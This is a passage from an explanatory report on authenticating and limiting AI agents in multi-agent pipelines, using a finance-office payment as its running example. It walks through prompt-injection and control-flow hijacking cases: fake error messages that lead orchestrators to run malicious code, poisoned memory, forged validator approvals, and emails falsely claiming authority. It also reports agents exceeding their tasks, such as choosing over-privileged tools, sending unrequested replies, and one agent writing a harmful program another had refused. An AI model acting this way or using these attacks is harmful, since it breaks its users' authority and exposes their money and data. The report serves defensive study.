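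The most established of these systems is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. When the executor starts, a separate component checks evidence such as which machine the executor runs on, which software it is running and which system launched it, so the executor doesn't need a stored password. If the evidence matches what the company registered, the component issues a new key and a credential for a name made up of a trust domain (here, the company) and a path (such as finance/executor). The credential might last an hour. The software renews it before it expires, and the evidence can be checked again at each renewal. The company can shut out an agent by no longer renewing its credential.

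Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never has access to the credentials. The software around the model holds the key and signs with it, so a prompt injection can't get the model to reveal the key. However, an attacker who takes over the agent can still use the agent's access.

With mutual TLS, the bank may see an intermediary's certificate instead of the executor's, because many companies send traffic through intermediaries that end one secure connection and start another. Kasselman and colleagues therefore describe ways to sign each request as well. One attaches a short-lived proof containing the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number, so the recipient can reject a copy.

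These arrangements work best inside one company. Between companies, A2A relies on the agent card, which the owner can choose to sign. The owner's software puts the card's contents into a standard format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, then signs those bytes and attaches the signature. A client that downloads the card repeats the formatting and checks the signature against the owner's public key. If a fraudster has replaced the supplier's address with their own, the check fails.

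The client still has to check that the key belongs to the supplier. The signature also does not show that the agent is good at the skills its owner claims for it on the card.

### One payment and its tokens

The executor's certificate identifies the executor but not the person it is working for. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar, can fill this gap. An authorization server issues tokens, often small signed files, which a service checks before granting access. An extension called token exchange lets one token name both a user and the agent acting for that user.

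In the finance office, the manager logs in and asks the supervisor to pay the software supplier. The supervisor receives a token that names the manager. Before passing on the job, it sends this token and its own credential to the authorization server. The server checks both, confirms that the supervisor may act for the manager, and returns a new token that names both the manager and the supervisor. The supervisor sends this token to the executor with the instruction to pay, and the executor makes a similar exchange to get a token for the bank.

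| Token | User | Acting agent | Earlier agent | Accepted by | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's | Finance manager | None | None | Supervisor | Request a payment |
| Supervisor's | Finance manager | Supervisor | None | Executor | Order this payment |
| Executor's | Finance manager | Executor | Supervisor | Bank | Make this payment |

Each token also has an expiry time and the authorization server's signature. The permissions can narrow at each step, though the exchange doesn't require it. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the bank can tell the company that the executor made it for the finance manager, on a job that came through the supervisor.

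Under the token exchange standard, the bank should base its decision on the user and the agent now acting, and treat earlier agents in the chain as information only. The researcher and the validator don't appear in the chain because neither passed on any authority. The tokens therefore fully record who authorised the payment but omit the researcher, which determined where the money went by finding the account number.

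An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. The server can make a stolen token useless on its own by binding it to its holder's key. One method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), puts a fingerprint of the executor's public key in the token. With every request, the executor also sends a fresh proof, signed with its private key, that covers the request's type and destination address. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce this proof, though one who controls the executor's machine may be able to.

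*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user personally sign the delegation, in a design with three tokens. The first is the ordinary identity token that a user gets at login. The second describes the agent, with a unique identifier and, if useful, its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to the other two, for example by their cryptographic fingerprints. It sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. A service that trusts the identity provider can then confirm that this user appointed this agent.

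One of their hypothetical examples shows why describing the agent matters. A doctor's agent logs into a medical portal with the doctor's own credentials, so the portal treats it as the doctor. The agent reads only text, so it skips a specialist's video assessment. It adds a standard note that it may not have used all the information, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent had presented a token listing its limitations, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

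### IDs that work across services

A bank that finds an agent misbehaving can cancel that agent's token, but the agent can keep using other services. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID that an agent would show to every service it uses. Each ID would belong to an instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if, say, an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would hold a unique identifier and other information, such as the company running the system, past incidents, safety certificates, and links to agents that created the instance or that the instance created.

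Chan and colleagues describe an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading websites without its user noticing. Each website can block it, but only the company that runs the agent can stop it everywhere. If the websites all report the same ID, that company can see that the complaints concern one agent and shut it down. In another example, a user's agent creates several others, possibly at different companies, and has them all make scam calls. Investigators who have the ID of one caller can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators might manage this without IDs by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time.

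Verified identity works only if an attacker can't alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one in someone else's name, or attach a real ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and signatures deal with the first two. Preventing the third is harder and requires tying the ID to each piece of the agent's output.

A public list of names doesn't provide that protection. *AICID* (2026) presents a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system has a permanent number and a page listing its model, human operator and published work. The registry resembles ORCID, which gives researchers permanent numbers. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably verify a claim to an ORCID number, and an AICID number would presumably have the same problem unless it came with a key.

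Revocation is also harder when an agent is shared. Suppose the finance office and the purchasing department both use the validator, and the finance office withdraws its permission. Cancelling the validator's identity would also disrupt purchasing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that treats delegations as links in a graph and cancels one link at a time. The validator stays available as long as an independent chain of valid permissions leads to it. Such a system needs an up-to-date record of every delegation, which is difficult to keep when the agents belong to different companies.

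### The Salesloft Drift breach

Stolen tokens caused one of the largest known breaches involving an automated chat agent. Drift, a Salesloft product, chats with people who visit its customers' websites and can pass the visitors' details to the customers' Salesforce databases. Customers had given Drift OAuth tokens to allow this.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported on 26 August 2025 that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many customers' Salesforce databases between 8 and 18 August. Google later put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700. According to Salesloft, the attackers had access to its GitHub account from March to June, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens there. The attackers searched the copied data for passwords and cloud keys that would give them access to other systems. Cloudflare, one of the victims,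 found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

The attackers had Drift's tokens, so Salesforce treated them as Drift, and they didn't need to fool a language model. Revocation worked well once someone had noticed the theft. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens, which closed this route into every customer's database at once.

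Binding the tokens to keys would have helped only if Drift had kept the keys somewhere safer than the tokens. Attackers inside the cloud systems may be able to steal both, or get the systems to sign requests for them. Keys stored in special hardware are harder to copy, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend using it where available.

### How long a stolen token works

A thief can use a stolen token until it expires or until someone revokes it. Let L be the token's lifetime and D the time from the theft until revocation takes effect. If the theft happens at a random moment in the token's life, the average time for which the thief can use it is

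D − D²/(2L) if D is shorter than L, and L/2 otherwise.

The table compares a 12-day delay, the time from the first reported use of Drift's tokens to their revocation, with a one-hour delay.

| Token lifetime | Average exposure, revoked after 12 days | Average exposure, revoked after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 11.2 days | 60 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 59 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
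| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Short token lifetimes make an enormous difference if a company is slow to notice thefts, but matter much less if it can revoke tokens within the hour. Most companies can't count on noticing a theft quickly, so they have a strong reason to keep lifetimes short.

But the calculation holds only if the thief can't renew the token. OAuth often gives an app a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A thief with a refresh token keeps access until someone revokes it, however quickly each access token expires. Drift's tokens included refresh tokens, so limiting access tokens to an hour would probably not have stopped the attackers on its own.

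Revocation can also take effect later than it appears to. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has revoked it. At such a service, a revoked token works until it expires, so the left-hand column can apply even to a company that reacts within minutes.

Software can also do a lot in a few minutes. At ten requests a second, a thief can make 1,500 requests in two and a half minutes, and a fraudulent payment takes only one. Short credential lifetimes therefore do more to limit the copying of a large database than to prevent a single expensive action.

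### Drafts and adopted standards

Much of this technology has been in use for years. The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in 2012, token exchange in 2020 and DPoP in 2023. OpenID Connect, which adds a standard way to log users in to OAuth, dates from 2014. SPIFFE is a published specification that many companies use, though it isn't an IETF standard. None of these was designed specifically for AI agents, and the documents that explain how to combine them for agents are still drafts.

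The document by Kasselman and colleagues is probably the furthest along at the IETF. The working group on workload identity, WIMSE, adopted it, and by September 2026 a version under the group's own name had replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which isn't yet a standard and may change a lot. At the June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said it felt more like a "shopping list of standards", because it didn't make clear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together. The group also had several earlier documents to finish first.

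Other drafts have less backing, since anyone can submit one. *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026) proposes standard fields for an agent's owner and abilities. Its "Standards Track" label describes the status Sharif hopes it will reach. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions so that permissions can pass through a chain of agents.

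The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges*, 2025). The group behind the paper can't write protocols, so that falls to the foundation's working groups. One of those working groups approved two early-stage drafts in June 2026 (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers permission to use MCP tools, and the other covers what happens when an agent needs approval before it can continue.

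NIST is still planning a demonstration. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how existing standards could apply to agents, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to revoke its keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk in November. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page now uses in place of AI), has a summary of the comments but no finished guide.

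The first NIST project will cover only agents inside organisations, not external agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible start, because a company can register its own agents and control where they run. But it postpones the cases where identity would help most, such as when a restaurant's agent receives an offer from a supplier's agent it has never dealt with. NIST acknowledges in its blog post that consumer services are harder too, because a business can't easily tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password.

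The FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for replacing passwords with passkeys, is working on that problem. In April 2026, it announced one working group on agent authentication and another on payments, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google contributed its protocol for agent payments, and Mastercard contributed a method for recording what the customer wanted to buy.

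### Privacy, registries and cost

If an agent shows the same ID everywhere, services can combine their records to build a profile of its user. Chan and colleagues liken this to the cookies that track people from one website to another. They also worry that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an ID, and that services could use IDs to rank people and turn some away unfairly.

Some of these problems have technical remedies. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let a user reveal only what a service needs. An agent could then prove that it acts for a verified adult without giving the adult's name. OpenID Connect also lets a provider give each service a different identifier for the same user. This makes tracking harder, but it also keeps two services from recognizing that the same agent attacked both of them. Someone therefore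 has to be able to connect the identifiers, and the main choice is who may do so and when.

A central registry would concentrate that power. Whoever can revoke an attacker's agents can also shut out a competitor's or a critic's, and a break-in at the registry would affect everyone who relies on it. Supporters can answer that verified identity doesn't need a single registry. Many different authorities issue certificates for websites, and each company using SPIFFE runs its own trust domain. South and colleagues note that verifiable credentials don't depend on one identity provider either, although making renewal and revocation run smoothly on a large scale would take extra work. They expect a mix of the two systems to be most practical.

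People who run agents on their own computers might have no company to vouch for them. Chan and colleagues suggest serving them with something like Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically and for free. That would keep these users from being locked out, but it would weaken one of the main arguments for IDs, because an attacker can get ten IDs as easily as one if they are free and require no proof of who is behind them. An ID helps to count attackers only if it is tied to something scarce, such as a verified person, a registered company or a deposit. Those requirements take time and money to meet, and they bring back the privacy problem.

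Giving IDs to agents that live for only a few minutes takes little computing power. A company with 10,000 agents and five-minute credentials would issue about 33 credentials a second, which ordinary servers can easily handle. Temporary agents don't need their own registry entries either. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with one part for the system and another for the instance, so software can generate the second part whenever an agent starts. The harder tasks are keeping track of who is responsible for each kind of agent and keeping the issuing system running. With five-minute credentials, an outage of more than five minutes would leave every agent in the company unable to prove its identity.

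IDs can also mislead. A user might lend an ID to someone else, or an attacker might steal one and leave an innocent person to take the blame. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. They recommend limited trials, starting with the activities in which agents can do the most harm, such as making large payments and contacting people. They suggest that services could slow down agents without IDs but shouldn't refuse them altogether.

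## The case for limiting what each agent can do

An executor with a valid ID can still send money to a fraudster if a web page has fooled it or an agent it relies on. The ID then mainly helps investigators trace the payment afterwards. Supporters of limited authority assume that agents will be fooled sooner or later, so they want ordinary software outside the model to control which actions go ahead.

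Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, turn this assumption into a test. A system passes only if the agent can't exceed its explicitly delegated authority even when an attacker writes everything the model produces. Most real attackers have less control than that, but a designer who builds for this case doesn't have to guess how often a particular trick will work on a particular model.

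*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests can't replace limits on what an agent can do. Refusal works for chatbots because the harm is in the text, where a model can learn to recognise it. But an order to pay $80 reads the same whether or not the agent should pay, because that depends on the authority behind the order, which the text doesn't contain.

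Telling the model what it may do helps only a little. *AIRGuard* (2026) reports a test in which attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 22% of the time. Writing the policy into the agent's instructions lowered the success rate to 17%. Software that inspected each tool call before it ran lowered the rate to 4%, but also blocked some legitimate work.

### Permissions that can only shrink

This position rests on least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975, long before language models. Agents don't reliably apply it to themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more access than the task needed in over 30% of cases.

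Hardy's capabilities offer a way to enforce the principle, because an agent can't take an action without the capability for it, even if something it read on a web page leads it to try. An agent that delegates work can pass on a weaker capability than its own.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give precise rules for this. Each grant names its holder and purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send to, and how many more times the permission may be passed on. An agent can create a new grant, the child, from its own grant, the parent, only if

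- purpose(child) falls within purpose(parent)
- data(child) ⊆ data(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". If C's permissions are contained in B's, and B's in A's, then C's are contained in A's. So no chain of agents, however long, can end with more authority than the user gave the first agent. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this by induction, provided that trusted software verifies every step. Each delegation reduces the depth, which is the number of delegations still allowed, so the chain can't go on forever. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it, which matters because an agent may start a queued job after the user has called off the task.

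Newer designs require this narrowing, which is optional in OAuth's token exchange. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), software follows the chain from the newest grant back to the original and checks the signature, the narrowing and any cancellation at each step. It treats a request for wider authority as malformed. The checks are fast, taking about 0.22 milliseconds per step in a system cited by *Access Control for Agentic AI*. But experience with these designs is limited. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes narrowing at each step as a "shared design intuition" among a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

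### Paying the printer

Suppose the finance manager may pay up to $500 to any of three approved suppliers: a printer, a courier and a web host. The manager asks the supervisor to settle an $80 printing bill. The supervisor gives the executor a grant to pay only the printer, up to $100. The executor can't contact the bank directly, so it sends its request to a payment gateway, an ordinary program that holds the bank credential and compares the request with both grants.

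The executor may do only what both grants allow, which is their intersection:

- Limit: min($500, $100) = $100
- Payees: {printer, courier, web host} ∩ {printer} = {printer}

| Executor's request | Manager's grant | Supervisor's grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 to the printer | Allowed | Allowed | Paid |
| $300 to the printer | Allowed | Over the limit | Refused |
| $80 to the courier | Allowed | Wrong payee | Refused |
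| $80 to a fraudster | Not an approved supplier | Wrong payee | Refused |

Taking over the supervisor wouldn't help the fraudster much. A compromised supervisor could write a grant for $900 to the fraudster's account, but the manager's grant would still cap the amount at $500, and the executor couldn't pay anyone because no payee is listed in both grants.

This works only if the limits apply to totals. If the $100 limit applied to each payment, a fooled executor could pay $100 again and again. A supervisor could also grant $100 to each of ten executors. Each grant would be well within the manager's $500 grant, but together the executors could spend $1,000. The gateway therefore has to keep a running total for the manager's grant and for each grant made from it.

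The gateway should also take the printer's account number from the company's own supplier records, which none of the agents can edit. If it used a number the researcher found on a web page, it might approve a payment to "the printer" that goes to the fraudster.

Now suppose there is no gateway, and the executor holds a standing credential, an API key that can pay anyone any amount, whatever the current task. The manager and the supervisor have both set sensible limits, but no software enforces them, and the supervisor's $100 limit is only text in a message. If other text leads the executor to send $5,000 to the fraudster, the bank receives a valid key and pays.

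Dantuluri and Sundi simulated this difference in 2,000 random delegation scenarios, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent could take all 8,100 with one shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed permissions. The simulation included no language model, and the size of the gap follows from the set-up, in which the shared credential allowed every action. The more useful lesson is that each tool a company connects to a shared credential gives every compromised agent more to misuse, while a narrow grant still covers only what the task needs. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells this kind of control.

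*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested the idea by running five small open models through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, with malicious instructions in something the model read. Software recorded the model's next request, then submitted the same request under several kinds of credential. With a broad credential, harmful actions went ahead in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model. With a credential limited to the task, no harmful actions went ahead, and the limits never blocked a request that the task permitted.

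In all, the models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. The limits didn't make the models harder to fool, and Hagverdiyev didn't check whether they then finished their original tasks correctly. Binding the limited credential to its holder's key, as DPoP does, made no difference, because the credential's rightful holder was making the harmful request.

A worm could therefore spread just as far among agents with narrow permissions. Yang and colleagues make the related point that an attack's effect depends on both the agents and the authority it can reach.

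### Checking the request as well as the tool

Many developers already limit which tools an agent has. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that a second check is also necessary. When an agent has a refund tool, for example, the system must still check whether it may refund this amount to this account for this customer.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents, which developers use to connect models to tools. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent can use, and they can check the form of a request, such as whether an amount is a number. By default, none of them checks whether the agent is allowed to use the particular values in the request. A fraudster's account number has the same form as a merchant's, so it passes. Developers can add their own check of the values. Mellafe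 Zuvic didn't examine what Stripe's remote servers might do after they receive a request.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The request stood in for a compromised model's output. LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system, but Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, refused it. ScopeGate checks that a policy covers the tool, that restricted values such as account numbers are on an approved list, and that any amount is under a ceiling. Some actions also need a unique key, which makes them harder to repeat. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including anything that causes an error.

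ScopeGate refused all 48 requests that Mellafe Zuvic had designed to get past it. An earlier version had let one through because the amount was "not a number", a special value that never tests as greater than a ceiling. ScopeGate also refused all 29 unauthorised requests that an attacking model made in 40 rounds, even though the model received the reasons for each refusal. These results come from the program's own author and a small set of attacks, so they don't rule out a way around it.

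The policy itself must come from outside the model. Mellafe Zuvic would forbid any approved list, ceiling or other rule that derives from a model's output at any stage, because an attacker who can change the agent's requests could then also change which requests are allowed. For the finance office, this rules out adding the account number that the researcher found to the list of approved payees.

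### Control-flow hijacking

A request can also be dangerous because of which agent receives it. In many systems, an orchestrator chooses the next agent after reading reports from the previous one. In control-flow hijacking, text that one agent reads causes the orchestrator to call a second agent, which acts with its own privileges. The first agent may have no dangerous tools.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, did this with false error reports. A user asks for the contents of a file or web page. The agent that opens it finds a fake error message with instructions to run a program to see the contents. The agent passes this on as an ordinary report, and the orchestrator, which is supposed to work around errors, asks the code-running agent to run the program. Triedman and colleagues describe the agents as confused deputies that make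 an outsider's request look like another agent's.

The tests covered three frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, on four OpenAI and Google models from 2024. In the main attack, a malicious web page tried to get the system to run harmful code. Averaged over the models, it succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Older prompt injections, which simply told an agent to do something else, almost never worked.

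Refusals by individual agents didn't always stop an attack. In one run, the agent that writes code refused to produce a harmful program. The agent that reads files then wrote one, with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In another run, the user asked about a harmless file, but the system also explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it. The models tested are now old, so the success rates may not apply to current ones. But the same kind of attack is still possible wherever an orchestrator treats a subagent's report as a reason to use another agent's privileges.

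In July 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack with Google's software for building agents. The company's *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* includes a version in which one web page plants a false user preference in an agent's memory, and a later visit to a different page triggers the harmful action. In another version, a model inspects web pages for attacks, but the attacker puts the malicious text in the page's address, which the model doesn't inspect. Trail of Bits advises developers to treat every agent as possibly compromised and to put security controls in the software that coordinates the agents, because an agent in charge of security can itself be fooled into reporting that nothing is wrong.

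Later research supports part of this advice. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* tested defences in which a model checks whether each call to another agent fits the user's goal. Attacks got past these checks even when an advanced model did the checking. The paper proposes ControlValve, which lists the permitted routes between agents before the task begins and blocks all others. If the user has asked only for a summary, the list can leave out the route from the web reader to the code runner.

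The list is only as reliable as whatever writes it, and in ControlValve a language model writes both the routes and the conditions for using them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the model may make them too loose, which would leave a security gap throughout the task even if no attacker had influenced the model.

### When the validator is already compromised

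In a September 2026 experiment, described in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested what happens when authority doesn't depend on an agent's judgement. Their four-agent system had the same roles as the finance office. The supervisor was an ordinary program that called the others in a fixed order. The researcher and the validator ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The executor could make real changes to a test database built from 1,000 Enron emails.

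Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran them three times under each main condition. With authorization on, before acting, the executor required a signed token that was valid once, for one task, and queried a separate program, the policy oracle, to check whether the rules allowed the action. The oracle read neither the retrieved documents nor the validator's reasoning.

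They used two measures:

- Unsafe action rate = unsafe tasks carried out ÷ all unsafe tasks
- Judgement bypass rate = unsafe tasks on which the attack bypassed the validator's review ÷ all unsafe tasks under attack

Someone who looked only at the first measure could wrongly conclude that a later check had stopped the damage in a system with a working validator.

In the first attack, called memory poisoning, a compromised routine replaced the validator, forged an approval and signed it with a stolen key. The judgement bypass rate was therefore 100% by design, with or without authorization, and does not show how easily an attacker can fool Gemma 4. Authorization reduced the share of unsafe tasks that the executor carried out from 100% to zero, and the executor still completed all the safe tasks.

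The researchers then switched the two checks on separately, in a single run of the 60 tasks:

| Checks in use | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy oracle only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token made no difference because the attacker had the key and could sign anything. It should help against an attacker without the key, but Safin and colleagues didn't test that.

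In the main trials, the oracle's policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to score the results, so a perfect score meant only that the executor had enforced the right answers. The researchers repeated the attacks with a handwritten policy based only on the proposed action and the data it would affect. This policy matched the labels on all 60 tasks, and again no unsafe action went ahead. But the same team wrote both the tasks and the policy, and it is much easier to write rules for 60 tasks with 13 types of action than for a whole company's work.

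The second attack put a false approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. No unsafe task went ahead, even without authorization, because the validator flagged the claim as suspicious. But the validator also rejected many safe tasks, including 49% of them when authorization was on. Authorization couldn't fix this because it can only block actions, not reverse the validator's rejections.

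To reduce the false alarms, Safin and colleagues added an observer between the researcher and the validator. The observer was another call to Gemma 4, instructed to remove claims that somebody had already approved the task. False alarms fell from 53 of 108 safe tasks (49%) to eight (7%). The validator also became slightly easier to fool. It approved three of 72 unsafe tasks, up from none, but the authorization checks stopped all three. The planted approvals were easy to spot, so the observer would probably do worse against subtler ones. Its mistakes did relatively little harm here because it couldn't authorize anything.

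### Harm within the rules

A fooled agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. The executor in the printing example could pay the printer $100 for an $80 bill, or pay for leaflets that never arrived. An agent with permission to read customer records and email customers could send one customer another's details.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that permissions alone can't prevent some of these harms. Suppose a check depends on who is acting, what kind of action it is and where the data is going, but not on the content. If it lets an agent post a harmless comment on a public website, it must also let the same agent post a secret there, because the two requests differ only in content.

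Tran-Truong and colleagues found the same limit in experiments. They ran a system of agents on five kinds of office work, with malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Narrowing the agents' permissions reduced the number of runs that leaked private data from 38 of 45 to nine, all in code review, the only job whose legitimate output outsiders could see. In a separate set of attacks, a program that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks because they involved sending private data to people entitled to it. They recommend combining narrow permissions with a content check, but using the check only where outsiders can read the result.

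Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make a broader objection in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They argue, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can stop every attack that relies on false claims about the circumstances without also blocking some legitimate requests. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The agent should probably pay if the claim is true and should not if it is false, but the email may look exactly the same in both cases. A rule that ignores such claims will block some legitimate refunds, and one that accepts them will let some attackers through. An automated attacker that adjusted the claimed circumstances succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted a fixed set of attacks more than 99% of the time.

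Supporters of limited authority can accept the argument and still dispute how much it matters. A program can't judge whether the sentence in the email is true, but it can check the company's expenses system for an approval. The decision then depends on whether a record exists rather than whether a claim sounds right. Some legitimate refunds will have to wait until somebody creates the record, which is a real drawback but often a tolerable one.

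One of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments also supports limiting an agent's tools. Users asked an agent only to summarise their email, but it had a tool for sending messages. When an incoming email claimed that the agent had authority to reply, an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, sent a reply 54% of the time. A version trained to resist prompt injection did so 88% of the time. Software that withheld the sending tool during summary requests would have reduced both figures to zero.

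### Rules for open-ended work

That solution works because a summary never requires sending anything. Rules are harder to write for a task whose details only become clear along the way. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment to match. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. Nobody can write a rule for exactly 1,200 before the agent has read the notice, and a fraudster may have tampered with it. A rule that allows any amount protects very little, and one that allows only the old amount prevents the agent from adjusting the payment.

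Sharma and colleagues tested five existing defences on the correct update and three updates with wrong amounts. Progent, which has a model write a list of permitted calls for each task, allowed all four. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, refused all four. AC4A, which has a model write a policy in advance, allowed all four with one model and refused all four with another. Only Permission Assistant and Claude Code's automatic mode allowed the correct update and refused the wrong ones they were given, although the latter was tested on only two of the three wrong amounts. Both gain flexibility by having a model judge each call as it comes, which gives back to the model some of the discretion that supporters of limited authority want to take away.

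Evidence from many tasks strengthens the case for tight rules. Sharma and colleagues built 10,471 test calls from 97 tasks and measured how much unneeded authority each defence left open. An unneeded call has a weight of 1 if it is a harmless read, rising to 27 if it does something irreversible to another person or to money. A defence's leakage is the total weight of the unneeded calls it allows, divided by the total weight of all those on offer. If a test offered ten unneeded reads and one unneeded, irreversible payment, a defence that allowed only the reads would score 10/37, or 27%, and one that allowed only the payment would score 73%. Two of the defences tested had almost the same leakage, but the slightly tighter one completed 37 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks, so a defence can evidently be stricter without being less useful. The scores depend on judgements about what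 each task needs, however, and the benchmark itself could confirm only 27% of those judgements.

Mistakes in a policy can let attacks through or block legitimate work. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single outside address to the permitted destinations, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. Describing the task's purpose too broadly blocked all 45 legitimate actions. They argue that someone can at least read a bad policy and correct it before anything goes wrong, whereas a model's tendency to be fooled is much harder to find by reading. Their system also refuses to send data to a new outside destination until a user or a company rule confirms it.

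Much office work is repetitive, so a company can write one policy for paying invoices and use it thousands of times. Payments suit this approach especially well because a limit on the amount and a list of approved accounts prevent most of the expensive mistakes. Nobody has an equally short rule for what a research agent may put in a report, or what a programming agent may change in the code it was asked to improve.

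## The case for keeping agents' contexts apart

A research agent's report can mislead every agent that reads it, even if the research agent never exceeded its permissions. Researchers who study information flow therefore focus less on actions than on controlling which text reaches the agent that makes the decision, because an agent chooses its next step from its context. Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics of this approach for ordinary computer programs in 1976.

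The finance office's four agents had separate contexts, but their messages carried the fraudster's text from one context to the next. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's message should be only "a bounded contribution" to the others' work. In their account, failure begins when a system treats messages between agents as trusted reasoning by default.

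### Fresh contexts, separate memories and fixed forms

The easiest way to keep contexts apart is to give each subagent a fresh one that contains only its task. Osmani explains that subagents in Claude Code report to the agent that created them and can't talk to one another. If a subagent reads a malicious page, most of the page's text disappears when the subagent finishes, and only its report remains. That report can still carry an attack. In Triedman and colleagues' tests, the false error messages that hijacked orchestrators arrived in ordinary reports. Claude Code's agent teams are less separate, because teammates have their own contexts but share a task list and write to each other directly.

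A developer can also keep a separate memory for each user and each task. This would have confined the instructions planted in the ChatGPT app's memory to the conversation in which the app read the malicious document. It also keeps one customer's details out of answers to another. However, an agent that can't read last year's notes has to look everything up again. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing up memory and privileges may prove more durable than filtering prompts.

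Agents can also exchange results in a fixed form instead of free text. The researcher might enter a number for the fee, choose a currency from a list and give the date of the web page. Ordinary software rejects anything else, so the researcher has nowhere to write that the supplier has changed banks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper that includes a stricter version, in which a separate subagent reads each file and answers only yes or no to a question about it. A malicious file can make its own subagent give the wrong answer, but it can't affect how the others read their files. The paper acknowledges that its designs work by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

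A fixed form limits how many different messages an attacker can send. One yes-or-no answer allows two messages and ten answers allow 1,024, whereas a paragraph of free text allows more than anyone could check in advance. But a single false answer can still do a lot of damage if the question is whether the manager has approved a payment, so a designer has to consider what each answer decides as well as how many answers are possible.

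### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping untrusted text away from the planning model altogether. The design uses two models. The privileged model plans and can call tools, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email, to go to the user's manager:

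1. The privileged model reads the request and asks for the latest email.
2. Ordinary software fetches the email and stores it under a name, EMAIL1. The privileged model sees only the name.
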